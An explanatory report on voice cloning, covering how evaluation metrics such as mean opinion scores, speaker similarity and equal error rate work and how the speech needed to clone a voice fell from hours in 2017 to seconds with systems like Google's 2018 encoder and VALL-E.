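# How much recorded speech it takes to clone a person's voice, whether detectors are keeping up, and what the trend predicts

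## Voice cloning and the measures used to judge it

In voice cloning, a computer uses recordings of a person to generate new speech in that person's voice. The technology can help people who are losing the ability to speak keep something close to their own voice, and it lets a studio dub an actor into another language without hiring a different voice. It is also used to commit crimes. *Voice Cloning*, a survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), describes a 2019 case in which a faked voice tricked a company's chief executive into transferring $243,000.

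The amount of recorded speech a cloning system needs determines whose voice it can copy. Politicians and actors have hours of clean speech online, while most people have left only a few voice messages and perhaps a short video. A system that needs five seconds of speech therefore puts far more people at risk than one that needs twenty minutes.

Researchers call the recording of the target person that a cloning system works from reference audio, a prompt or, least ambiguously, enrollment audio. Systems use it in two main ways. In speaker adaptation, engineers take a speech model already trained on many voices and train it further on the target's recordings. Zero-shot cloning leaves the model unchanged. A separate network called a speaker encoder turns the enrollment audio into a short list of numbers describing the voice (192 or 512 in some common encoders), which the speech model takes as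 input alongside the text. Some newer systems skip the encoder and treat the clip itself as the beginning of the speech they generate.

Text-to-speech starts from text, while voice conversion starts from a recording of another speaker. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) describes voice conversion as replacing that speaker's vocal identity with the target's while keeping the words. This is difficult because the same signal carries both the speaker's identity and the words, which *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls "entangled". One older approach had both speakers record the same sentences and learned a mapping from one to the other. Current systems extract separate representations of the words and the voice, then combine the words with the target's voice. At the extreme, a system can transcribe the first speaker and feed the transcript to a text-to-speech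 model, which makes the two techniques nearly the same.

Azzuni and El Saddik use "voice cloning" only for text-to-speech, and note that other researchers use it for any technology that imitates a speaker. The narrower definition is better suited to questions about recording length, because in voice conversion a human performer usually supplies much of the timing and intonation, so the system needs less information from the target's recording.

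### Natural, alike, or detectable

Saying a voice clone "sounds real" could mean that it sounds human, that it sounds like the person it copies, or that the listener can't tell it from a recording of that person. Each of these has its own measure, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

To measure naturalness, researchers play clips to listeners, who rate each one, usually from 1 to 5. The average rating is the mean opinion score. In the listening test of *kNN Retrieval for Simple and Effective Zero-Shot Multi-speaker Text-to-Speech* (2024), 5 meant "completely natural speech" and 1 meant completely unnatural speech, with half points allowed. The test defined natural as sounding like a native English-speaking human, so an accurate clone of someone with a strong French accent should score lower because of the accent. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with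 a Foreign Accent?* (2026) separates two senses of naturalness, resemblance to human speech and fit with the context, and tests how four wordings of the question affect listeners' answers.

Likeness has two measures. The similarity rating comes from people, who hear the clone next to a real recording of the target and judge whether the same person is speaking. The similarity score comes from a program. Zheng and Maleki (2025), in *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, give the standard recipe: run the real recording and the clone through a speaker-recognition model, which returns a list of numbers for each, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists. If the lists are *a* and *b*, that is

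similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and sits near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

Programs that score how similar two voices are capture only some features of a voice. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tried to predict measurable features of speech from the lists of numbers that seven such programs produce. They could predict average pitch and voice quality well, but mostly not speaking rate, the length of vowel-like sounds or variation in pitch. A clone with the right timbre but the wrong rhythm could therefore still score highly. Listeners who don't know the target also struggle to judge these habits of speech, so someone who knows the person well, such as a sister, might notice a difference that both the program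 and a listening test miss.

A cloned voice can sound natural without sounding much like the person it copies. *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) reports a test in which 200 listeners rated 20 cloning systems, with the same speakers for every system. Real recordings averaged 3.70 for naturalness and 4.37 for similarity to the target speaker. MaskGCT scored 3.28 and 4.39, so listeners rated it noticeably less natural than real speech but just as close to the target speaker. TorToiSe was almost as natural as MaskGCT, at 3.22, but scored only 2.73 for similarity.

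### The equal error rate, worked through

Whether a clone can be told from a real recording is a separate question, and it is often judged by software. A detector scores each clip for how likely it is to be synthetic, regardless of who is speaking. Its user picks a threshold and treats every clip that scores above it as fake. Raising the threshold reduces the number of real recordings wrongly flagged but lets more fakes through. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings flagged equals the share of fakes missed.

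Take ten real clips and ten fakes, with invented scores from 0 (surely real) to 100 (surely fake):

- Real clips: 4, 9, 13, 18, 22, 27, 35, 44, 57, 68
- Fake clips: 31, 46, 55, 63, 72, 79, 84, 88, 93, 97

| Threshold | False alarms (real clips called fake) | Misses (fakes called real) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 60 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

At a threshold of 50, the two columns match, so the EER is 20%. A detector that separated the real and fake clips completely would have an EER of 0%. If the fakes had received the same ten scores as the real clips, any threshold would flag equal numbers of each. A threshold that flagged three of each, for example, would produce three false alarms and seven misses. The two errors would be equal only if it flagged five of each, so an EER of 50% means the detector does no better than chance.

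The EER conveniently summarizes a detector's accuracy in one number, but it overstates how well the detector would work in practice. The threshold of 50 above was easy to find because the correct answers were already known, whereas a bank has to set its threshold before the calls come in. The EER also ignores how rare fakes are. If one call in a thousand is a clone, a detector with a 20% error rate will wrongly flag about 200 honest callers to have an 80% chance of catching each clone.

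Speaker verification, which tests whether a recording is of a claimed person, also uses the equal error rate (EER). People who build clones use it too, but they want it to be high. In the procedure Carbonneau and colleagues describe, evaluators score pairs of real recordings of one person and pairs in which one recording is a clone, then look for a threshold that separates the two sets of scores. If the clones are poor enough for a threshold to separate the sets completely, the EER is 0%. If the test cannot distinguish the clones from real recordings, the EER is 50%.

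Detecting synthetic speech is a different task from verifying who is speaking. A recording of a skilled impressionist is real human speech, so a perfect detector should pass it, and only speaker verification might reject it.

### Why numbers from different studies don't compare

Azzuni and El Saddik compiled tables of published results in which VALL-E, a system Microsoft announced in 2023, appears repeatedly. Its similarity score is 0.47 in one paper and 0.89 in another, and its similarity rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the versions tested, since Microsoft did not release the model and other groups had to build their own. But much of it probably comes from how similarity was measured.

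Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, so a clip's rating depends on the other clips in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) showed this in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* by rerunning an old test of 187 systems with only the better ones, down to the top 11. Nobody had given any of those 11 a rating of 1 in the original test, but many 1s appeared in the smallest test, and one system's score fell by 1.28 points on the five-point scale. Cooper and Yamagishi also point out that Tacotron 2, a well-known text-to-speech system, scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. Those studies differed in nearly everything, as they note, but a rising standard of comparison would produce a similar decline.

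Studies also use different scales to rate how alike two voices sound. In *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations* (Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek, 2025), listeners rated likeness from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning even odds that both voices belonged to the same person. No formula converts these scores to ratings out of 5.

Scores also depend on whose voices are cloned. Zheng and Maleki scored one unmodified system, F5-TTS, at 0.675 and 0.679 on two English test sets and 0.763 on a Mandarin one. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Francis, Netzorg and colleagues, 2026) tested six cloning systems on 14 speakers who identify as other than cisgender and 14 speakers from a general collection, mostly presumed cisgender, using about ten seconds of audio from each. For one system, XTTS, listeners rated the similarity of the first group's clones at 43 out of 100 and the second group's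 at 55, while three speaker-recognition models found almost no gap. The listening test was small (16 people, 8 of the voices), so the exact figures may not hold up, but the listeners and the models clearly disagreed.

Similarity scores depend most on the speaker-recognition model used to compute them. Kunešová and colleagues measured the same clones with four such models, reporting cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, so lower means closer. The average distance to the target ranged from 0.231 to 0.674 depending on the model. A cloning system can also score higher when the model judging it is built into the system. *SIG-VC* (2021) expected this for its voice-conversion system and therefore checked the results with a second model. The recording used for comparison can also change the score. *SD-Eval* (2024) lists a system called CLaM-TTS at 0.49 against the target's original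 recording and 0.54 against a version of that recording that the system had encoded and rebuilt.

Clip length and noise also distort these measures. Carbonneau and colleagues sorted one person's real recordings into a short pile and a long pile, then used seven speaker models to try to separate them. The EER should have been 50% because the speaker was the same, but it was between 30% and 39%. This complicates studies of how many seconds of speech a clone needs. If the enrollment audio is also the recording used for comparison, lengthening it changes both the clone and the reference used to judge it.

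Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise reviewers that mean opinion scores from separate papers or separate tests cannot be meaningfully compared, and that researchers who want a comparison should include the rival systems in their own listening test. A standard from the ITU (2016), the United Nations telecommunications agency, sets out the minimum information that should accompany such a score. The gap between synthetic and real speech within one test can be compared across tests, at least roughly. For example, a score of 0.49 seems very low, but real recordings in the same table score only 0.68.

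### Three meanings of "seconds needed"

The claim that a system "needs three seconds" of speech can mean at least three things. One is the shortest accepted length, which is the least enrollment audio the makers say their system can work from. Advertisements use this figure, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the result.

The saturation length is the amount of enrollment audio beyond which more audio stops improving the likeness. A system's design sometimes sets an upper limit on it. The baseline system that Kunešová and colleagues tested takes ten segments of about 2.67 seconds each from the enrollment audio and averages its encoder's outputs for them, so it uses about 27 seconds of speech even when given an hour.

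Neither figure tells us what a given quality of copy costs. For that we need the length at fixed likeness: choose how close the clone must be, then ask how much enrollment audio gets there. Write *L*(*n*, *t*) for the likeness that a system of year *t* reaches from *n* seconds, on one stated measure with one stated set of speakers. Then

*n*\*(*q*, *t*) = the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*, *t*) ≥ *q*

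where *q* is the likeness demanded. An invented pair of systems, both of which accept clips as short as three seconds, shows how far the three meanings can diverge:

| Enrollment audio | Similarity score, older system | Similarity score, newer system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 30 seconds | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 60 seconds | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 120 seconds | 0.50 | 0.66 |

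The newer system needs 3 seconds of speech to reach a likeness of 0.50, while the older one needed 30. This is the comparison that matters to someone wondering whether a voicemail greeting is enough to clone their voice. The shortest accepted length is the same for both systems. The saturation length has doubled from 30 seconds to 60, but this doesn't mean that the newer system needs more speech to produce an equally close copy.

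If the required likeness is 0.60 instead, the older system never reaches it, because its likeness levels off at 0.50. No *n* satisfies the condition, so *n*\* is infinite by convention. Real systems have ceilings as well. Kunešová and colleagues gave their baseline system 30 seconds of each target's speech. As measured by one speaker model, its clones were an average distance of 0.524 from the target's real recordings, compared with 0.277 for other real recordings of the same person and 0.593 for those of the most similar other speaker among the 24. The clones were therefore closer to the target than any other speaker was, but much farther away than the target's own recordings. The encoder was already using as much audio as it could, so a longer clip would hardly have closed the gap. If *q* is set to the likeness between two real recordings of the same person, *n*\* for that system is in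 effect infinite.

A chart of shortest accepted lengths can therefore fail to show progress. When a better model, or speaker adaptation in place of zero-shot cloning, lifts the ceiling past *q*, a finite amount of speech becomes enough to reach *q*, where previously no amount was.

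## From twenty minutes to five seconds, 2017 to 2018

At the start of 2017, cloning a person's voice usually took hours of their recorded speech. *VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017) gave 10 hours as an example of what a commercial custom voice required, plus many hours of manual labeling of the recordings. Neural networks had not reduced the amount of speech needed, since a model built around a single voice learned from about 20 hours of it.

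Most of those 20 hours taught the model things that have little to do with the speaker, such as which sounds letters stand for and how pitch moves through a sentence. A model of a second person had to learn all of this again from 20 hours of that person's speech.

Arık, Diamos and colleagues (2017) avoided the repetition in *Deep Voice 2*. Working at Baidu, the Chinese search company, they trained one system on many speakers at once and gave each speaker a short list of numbers, 16 or 32 for each part of the system. All the speakers shared the rest of the network, which learned from everyone's recordings. They trained it on VCTK, a public collection of 44 hours of speech from 108 people, or about 24 minutes each, and trained another version on 477 audiobook narrators with 30 minutes each. To check that the voices stayed distinct, they built a classifier to identify the speaker in a clip.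 On VCTK, it was right for 99.9% of the clips from their best-sounding version and 99.7% of the real recordings.

That result is only weak evidence that the voices would fool someone who knows the speakers, because a clip passes if it resembles its own speaker more than it resembles any of the other 107. The clips also sounded plainly synthetic, with a naturalness rating of 3.53 against 4.65 for real speech. Deep Voice 2 could speak only in voices from its training set. Arık and colleagues left it to future work to test whether someone could add a new speaker by freezing the network and learning only a new list of numbers.

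### VoCo and Lyrebird

By then the public had already heard of a much smaller requirement. In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, which could add words to a recording in the speaker's own voice after a sample of about 20 minutes. Adobe described it as a research project, not yet a product, according to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016). The version on stage did not use deep learning, according to its presenter, Zeyu Jin, in fxguide's *What sorcery is this?*, although many viewers had assumed it did.

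VoCo built new words from pieces of a narrator's recording. Given the recording and its transcript, the program first picked the ready-made synthetic voice that sounded most like the narrator. When an editor typed a new word, that voice spoke it, and the program searched the recording for snippets that matched the sounds and joined smoothly. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the program built "purchase" from the start of "pursue", the middle of "speeches" and the end of "this".

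They tested it on four voices with 40 minutes of recordings each, replacing one word in each sentence. Listeners mistook the automatically edited sentences for originals 57% of the time for the female voices and 68% for the male ones. (Princeton's announcement, Emery (2017), *Technology edits voices like text*, rounds this to more than 60%.) These rates are good, but every other word in the sentence was genuine. The published system handled only a word or short phrase, because the stock voice's unnatural intonation carried over into anything longer, though fxguide reported that VoCo could create whole sentences.

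The method needed a long recording because it took every sound in the new word from the narrator's own speech. The recording had to contain a usable snippet of each sound next to each of its likely neighbors. Jin and colleagues got the length down to between 20 and 40 minutes partly by letting near-equivalent sounds stand in for each other. With much less than that, the program would start to lack snippets it needed.

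Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, announced in April 2017 that it could copy a voice from one minute of audio. The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice from just 1 minute* (2017) noted that the recording didn't need to contain any of the words the copy would speak. Alexandre de Brébisson, a co-founder, told Scientific American (*New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*) that "different voices share a lot of information", so a system that has learned several voices can learn another quickly. Deep Voice 2 relies on the same idea, which Lyrebird extended to people outside the training set.

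But one minute was only the shortest recording accepted. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University unconnected to the company, heard buzzing and a faint robotic quality in the samples, and noticed that the voices had no breathing sounds.

### Fitting a new speaker into a finished model

Researchers had been adapting speech synthesizers to new speakers for years. In July 2017, Taigman, Wolf and colleagues (2017) at Facebook measured how much the result depended on the length of the recording in *VoiceLoop*. They trained a model on 85 VCTK speakers, froze it, and then used it to imitate 16 new speakers, which the Baidu team had left for later. For each new speaker, they started with a random list of numbers and gradually adjusted it until the model's output was as close as possible to that person's recordings. This required transcripts as well as audio, because the model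 had to attempt the same sentences.

A classifier named the right speaker for 87.6% of the generated clips when the system had an average of 23.65 minutes of speech per person, and for 64.4% when it had two sentences, about 10 seconds. Guessing among 16 people would succeed about 6% of the time, so 10 seconds was enough to capture a good deal of the voice. But both figures are well below the 99% or more that the same design reached for voices it had learned from the start, and Taigman and colleagues noticed that a new speaker's accent had to be fairly close to those in the training set.

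### Baidu's two methods

Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, compared this approach with one that requires no further training on the new person. Both start from the same kind of model, which we can write as

speech = *f*(text; *W*, *e*)

where *W* stands for the shared network's settings, about 25 million numbers, and *e* is the list of numbers for one speaker. The Baidu team trained the model on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with 820 hours of speech from 2,484 people. That training found the shared *W* and an *e* for every reader. Cloning then comes down to finding the right numbers for somebody who wasn't among them.

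In speaker adaptation, the system repeatedly generates sentences that the new person has recorded, measures how much its versions differ from the recordings, and adjusts its numbers to shrink the difference. It can change *e* alone, as VoiceLoop did, or both *e* and *W*. Changing both gives the model far more freedom to match the voice, but with so little audio it may memorize the few sentences it has and do badly on new ones, so the engineers have to stop the training early.

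Speaker encoding replaces the repeated adjustment with a second network that estimates *e* directly from audio. The steps are:

1. Train the main model on many speakers, which yields a known *e* for each of them.
2. Train the second network, the speaker encoder, to take a few clips from one of those speakers and predict that speaker's *e*.
3. Optionally, train the two networks together for a while so that the main model learns to compensate for the encoder's mistakes.
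4. For a new person, run the clips through the encoder and give the result to the main model. No transcript is necessary.

The team first tried training both networks together from scratch, but the encoder drifted toward predicting an average voice for everybody.

Cloning a voice took about 8 hours when only *e* was adjusted, but between half a minute and 5 minutes when the whole model was adjusted, because that needed far fewer rounds. The encoder took between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. It also required storing only 512 numbers for each voice, while adjusting the whole model required storing a separate copy of all 25 million.

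Listeners used a 4-point scale to rate how similar clones of the 108 VCTK speakers sounded to real recordings. Pairs of real clips from the same person averaged 3.91, and pairs from different people averaged 1.52.

| Method | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, speaker's list only | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Adaptation, whole model | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Encoder, without step 3 | 2.48 | 2.85 |
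| Encoder, with step 3 | 2.59 | 2.77 |

A sample here is one short clip. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a Google paper from later that year, gives the median length of VCTK clips as 3.3 seconds, including silence. Ten clips therefore come to roughly half a minute.

With one clip, most of the gaps between methods were about the size of the margin of error or smaller, but with ten, whole-model adaptation scored highest. If we treat 1.52 as the score for a stranger and 3.91 as the score for the person, whole-model adaptation covered about 45% of the distance with one clip and 69% with ten, where it scored 3.16. At ten clips, more than 70% of the judgments for every method were on the "same speaker" side. Still, the clones fell well short of the real person's similarity score, and they sounded artificial,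 with naturalness ratings between 2.67 and 3.16 at ten clips, compared with 4.66 for real speech.

In a second experiment in the same paper, the team trained the main model on only 84 speakers and cloned 16 others. Adjusting *e* alone scored 2.42 with one clip and 2.37 with a hundred. The extra audio didn't help, and Arık and colleagues attributed this to the limited variety of speakers in the training set. Adjusting *e* can only select among the kinds of variation that the shared network has learned, and 84 people don't cover enough of them. An encoder trained on so few people also generalized poorly to new ones.

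### Google's separately trained encoder

If variety of speakers matters, training on more people should help, but speech for training a text-to-speech system is expensive because it has to be clean and transcribed. Baidu's encoder needed such speech too, because it learned to reproduce lists of numbers from the speech model and so could learn only from speakers in that model's training set.

Jia and colleagues removed the dependence by training the encoder on a different job altogether. Their system has three networks, each trained on its own:

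- The speaker encoder learned speaker verification. It turned each clip into a list of 256 numbers, and training pulled the lists for two clips of the same person together and pushed the lists for different people apart. For this it needed to know only which clips shared a speaker. Google had 36 million voice-search clips from 18,000 people in the United States, without transcripts, and the recordings could be noisy.
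- The synthesizer, based on Google's Tacotron 2, turned text into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the speech has at each frequency from moment to moment. It received the encoder's list alongside the text. It did need transcripts, and learned from either about 100 VCTK speakers or 1,172 audiobook readers.
- The vocoder, a network called WaveNet, turned the spectrogram into sound.

To clone someone, the system cuts a clip of about five seconds into overlapping 0.8-second windows, runs the encoder on each and averages the results. The synthesizer then reads any text in the voice that the average describes. This requires no retraining and no transcript of the clip.

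Five seconds is enough for this because the system has already learned most of what it needs from other speakers. The clip contains only a small part of the sounds of English, far too few for VoCo. But the encoder has already been trained on thousands of people to separate differences between speakers from differences in wording or background noise, and the synthesizer has learned how differences between speakers affect all the sounds of the language. The clip only has to show where the new speaker falls among the voices the system can already produce.

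Jia and colleagues tested whether the system had learned more than the voices of its training speakers. They gave the synthesizer random lists of numbers that didn't represent any real person. The resulting voices didn't closely match anyone in the training data, and they sounded nearly as natural as clones of real people from the same setup (3.65 against 3.82).

The best evidence that the encoder's training matters comes from an experiment in which they kept the synthesizer's training data the same, cloned held-out audiobook readers, and changed the data behind the encoder:

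| Speakers used to train the encoder | Similarity rating (1 to 5) | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (same readers as the synthesizer) | 2.23 | 16.60% |
| 1,200 (other readers) | 2.27 | 15.32% |
| 2,400 | 2.43 | 11.95% |
| 8,400 | 2.54 | 10.14% |
| 18,000 | 3.03 | 5.08% |

For the last column, a speaker verification program compared each clone with a set of enrolled real people. A lower EER means a better clone, because the program more reliably matched it to the right person.

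On this similarity scale, clips of two different people of the same sex averaged 1.83, and two real clips of the same reader averaged 4.33. Clones made with an encoder trained on 1,200 speakers were therefore only slightly more like their targets than a stranger of the same sex, while those made with an encoder trained on 18,000 scored about halfway between the two averages. In both cases, the clones used a few seconds of the target's speech.

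The number of speakers wasn't the only thing that changed between rows, though. The two encoders trained on the fewest speakers were also smaller networks. The 18,000 speakers supplied 36 million clips, compared with about 1.2 million from the celebrity recordings that provided most of the speakers in the row above. The 18,000 also spoke American English, like most of the audiobook readers. Some of the jump from 2.54 to 3.03 may come from more speech per person or a better match of accents. But the score also rose steadily through the earlier rows, so the variety of speakers probably contributed.

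The synthesizer also needed to be trained on a variety of speakers. The version trained on about 100 VCTK speakers produced very natural speech, at 4.28, but its clones of audiobook readers scored only 1.82 for similarity, about the same as two different speakers of the same sex. The version trained on 1,172 audiobook readers cloned VCTK speakers at 2.77.

### How far the copies fell short

In Google's best result for people outside the training data, clones of VCTK speakers averaged 3.28 for similarity, between "moderately similar" and "very similar" on the listeners' scale. Two real clips of the same person averaged 4.67. Naturalness was much closer, at 4.20 for the clones and 4.49 for real speech. Jia and colleagues concluded that the system captured a person's sex, pitch range and general vocal quality but lost finer habits of speech. It also missed accents, because the encoder had learned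 only from North American voices and most VCTK speakers are British. Some listeners commented that the clone's accent was wrong.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether software could tell a clone from its target. They enrolled ten real audiobook readers in a verification program, along with a synthetic version of each one, and had the program sort clips among the 20 voices. The equal error rate was 2.86%. A clone's clips had a similarity score above 0.6 with the real person, but above 0.7 with other clips of the same clone. They took this as a safety result, concluding that their clones resembled the targets but not closely enough for the program to confuse the two.

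The setup made the program's task easier, however, because it already had samples of each clone to compare with. A bank that has enrolled only its real customers doesn't have those samples. The 5.08% in the table above comes from a setup closer to the bank's situation, where the program usually matched the clone to the person it copied.

### Where the cost went

Voice cloning in 2018 used far more recorded speech than in 2017, but almost none of it came from the person whose voice was cloned.

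| System | Speech from the person copied | Speech from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Single-voice model, 2017 | about 20 hours | none |
| Deep Voice 2, 2017 | about 24 minutes | 107 speakers, about 44 hours |
| VoiceLoop, 2017 | 10 seconds to 24 minutes, with transcripts | 85 speakers |
| Baidu's encoder, 2018 | one to ten clips of about 3 seconds | 2,484 speakers, 820 hours |
| Google's system, 2018 | about 5 seconds | 1,172 speakers, 436 hours with transcripts; 18,000 speakers, 36 million clips without |

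Google's voice-search clips had a median length of 3.9 seconds, so together they total about 39,000 hours. A laboratory has to gather that much speech only once. After that, cloning each additional voice takes a few seconds of audio, and the speaker doesn't have to cooperate or even know.

The amounts of speech in the middle column didn't produce equally good likenesses, and the five-second copies were worse. Google's listening test allows a fairly direct comparison, because it included a version of the system that worked like Deep Voice 2, with each VCTK speaker's recordings in the training data and a learned list of numbers for each speaker. That version scored 4.17 for similarity, against 3.28 for speakers who weren't in the training data and were copied from a five-second clip. Someone who wanted a likeness of 4 on that scale in 2018 still needed minutes of the target's speech. This is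 one reason to be careful about extrapolating from the drop from 20 minutes to 5 seconds.

An impersonator could not close the gap just by finding a longer recording, either. A year later, Luong and Yamagishi (2019) observed in *A Unified Speaker Adaptation Method for Speech Synthesis* that these systems did little better with a lot of the target's speech than with a little. They blamed the design, which required everything the system learned about a new person to fit into one short list of numbers.

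## Closer copies from the same few seconds, 2019 to 2026

The amount of speech that cloning systems need has hardly changed since 2018, when Google's needed five seconds. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) advertises cloning from three seconds. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, requires ten for the model it released in September 2026, according to *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes* (Rakt, 2026). Google's own product from the same month needs thirty, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). A chart of advertised lengths would therefore show Google getting worse since 2018, but Google may simply have less reason to keep the recording short. It checks for consent before it clones a voice, so the speaker is presumably on hand and can easily record half a minute.

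From 2019 to 2022, copies became closer mostly through refinements to the two methods that Baidu had compared. For speaker adaptation, some researchers turned to meta-learning, which Azzuni and El Saddik describe as two nested loops. The outer loop searches for good starting values for the network, and the inner loop adapts the network from those values to a new voice with very little data. Other researchers built better speaker encoders. By late 2022, researchers at Microsoft considered YourTTS (Casanova and colleagues, 2022), an encoder-based model that anyone could download, the strongest zero-shot system. They used it as the baseline for a system that worked differently.

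### Speech as a sequence to continue

That system was VALL-E. Luong and Yamagishi had blamed the short list of numbers for the poor returns from longer recordings, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, did without the list. They built VALL-E around a language model, a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence. A chatbot uses one to continue a text, and VALL-E uses one to continue a recording. It works like this:

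1. EnCodec, a program that compresses audio and later rebuilds it, cuts the enrollment audio into 75 slices per second. It describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, the second corrects some of the remaining error, and so on to the eighth. Three seconds of speech become 225 slices, or 1,800 codes.
2. VALL-E converts the transcript of the recording and the new text into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and joins them into one sequence.
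3. The language model takes the phonemes and the first code of each of the 225 slices. It predicts the first code of slice 226, adds that to the sequence, predicts slice 227, and carries on until it has spoken the text.
4. A second network fills in the other seven codes for every new slice, one level at a time, using all eight levels of the enrollment audio as a guide.
5. EnCodec turns the finished codes back into sound.

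In symbols, step 3 generates the new codes *c* from the phonemes *x* and the recording's codes *r* according to

*p*(*c* | *x*, *r*) = the product, over all new slices *t*, of *p*(*c*ₜ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁, *r*, *x*)

The recording *r* appears in every term, so it influences every slice of the new speech. When Wang and colleagues withheld the recording from the first network but not the second, the average similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

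Wang and colleagues trained the language model on 10- to 20-second stretches of audiobooks, with no examples of cloning. To predict the next slice of a stretch well, the model has to keep the same voice, pace and room acoustics. It therefore continues a stranger's three-second recording in the same way, as if it were the opening of another audiobook.

This explains some side effects. When the enrollment audio had an echo, the new speech had one too, while YourTTS produced clean sound. An angry recording led to angry speech, although Wang and colleagues supported this with sample clips, not measurements. VALL-E also picks each code partly at random, so the same sentence comes out a little differently each time, as it does when a person repeats it.

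The training data was the other big change. Wang and colleagues used 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, when other text-to-speech systems learned from 600 hours at most. The recordings came without transcripts, so the team transcribed them with speech recognition software and accepted its mistakes. All 60,000 hours went into training the network that generates speech in VALL-E, whereas the equivalent part of Google's 2018 system had learned from only 436 hours, although its encoder had far more.

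### How close three seconds came

Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E on two collections of voices that were not in its training data, using a three-second recording of each person. Six native speakers rated how similar the cloned voices sounded to the originals on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Clips | LibriSpeech (audiobooks), 40 speakers | VCTK (varied accents), 60 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 3.45 | 3.70 |
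| VALL-E | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| Real recordings | 4.50 | 4.29 |

On LibriSpeech audiobooks, VALL-E scored only 0.12 below real recordings, which is about the margin of error, while YourTTS scored more than a full point below. On VCTK, VALL-E's gap was 0.48. Wang and colleagues attribute this to accents. VALL-E's training audiobooks contain few accented readers, so a Scottish or Indian voice was less like anything in its training data. Google's encoder had failed on British accents in 2018 for much the same reason. LibriSpeech was also an easy test for VALL-E because its recordings come from the same volunteer audiobook project as the training data.

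A later experiment supports the explanation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VALL-E 2*, trained a successor on different amounts of speech. On audiobook voices, 10,000 hours did nearly as well as 50,000, but on VCTK the similarity score kept rising with more data.

YourTTS looks better on VCTK than it should, because 49 of the 60 voices were in its training data. VALL-E beat it anyway.

In Google's 2018 test on VCTK, clones made from a five-second clip scored 1.39 points below real recordings for likeness. In VALL-E's 2023 test on the same collection, clones made from three seconds scored 0.48 points below. Google had come that close (0.50) only with voices whose recordings, about 24 minutes per person, were in the training data. Three seconds in 2023 therefore gave about the same likeness as 24 minutes in 2018, which is nearly 500 times as much speech. The comparison is approximate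 because the two tests had different listeners. The shortest accepted clip went from five seconds to three.

But VALL-E sometimes slurred, dropped or repeated a word, so a speech recognition program got 5.9% of the words wrong in VALL-E's audiobook clones, compared with 2.2% in the real recordings. The gap between clones and real recordings was also wider in the speaker-recognition model's scores than in the listeners' judgments. The average similarity score was 0.580 for VALL-E's clones, 0.754 for pairs of real recordings and 0.337 for YourTTS.

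### The claim of human parity

In June 2024, Chen and colleagues announced that VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity". They meant that its clones matched or beat real recordings on word accuracy, naturalness and similarity.

VALL-E 2 is mostly VALL-E with two fixes. VALL-E drew its codes at random from all the possibilities, which sometimes produced a bad one, but restricting it to the most likely codes could trap it in a loop. VALL-E 2 draws from the most likely codes, then checks how often the chosen code appears among the last ten. If it appears too often, the system draws again from the full range. The second fix is to predict codes in small groups, so there are fewer steps where the model can make an error.

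The parity claim comes from listening tests on LibriSpeech and VCTK, and Chen and colleagues say it applies only to those datasets. Twenty native speakers of American English rated the speech. On LibriSpeech, the clones averaged 4.61 for similarity and the real recordings averaged 4.13.

A clone could score higher than the real speaker because listeners were judging how closely each clip resembled one particular recording of the person. A real speaker's next sentence may be faster or more cheerful, or come from a different distance to the microphone, whereas a clone imitates the recording's delivery and sound. A score above the real speaker's therefore probably means that the test could no longer measure improvement. The original VALL-E, retrained for comparison, also beat the real recordings, at 4.45. A year earlier, it had scored below them on the same collection of voices. The 2024 test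 used a different panel of listeners, and its enrollment audio was a whole sentence of 4 to 10 seconds instead of a three-second excerpt. The margins of error were also wide, up to 0.32 on 40 test cases.

On VCTK, which was harder, the claim held only for the shortest recordings. With three seconds of enrollment audio, two versions of VALL-E 2 scored 4.42 and 4.47, and real speech scored 4.47. With ten seconds, the better version scored 4.26 and real speech scored 4.74.

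The clones didn't match real speech on the speaker-recognition model's scores for either collection. On LibriSpeech, the clones scored 0.643 and real speech scored 0.779. Part of that gap comes from the codec, because real recordings that were only encoded and decoded with EnCodec scored 0.715.

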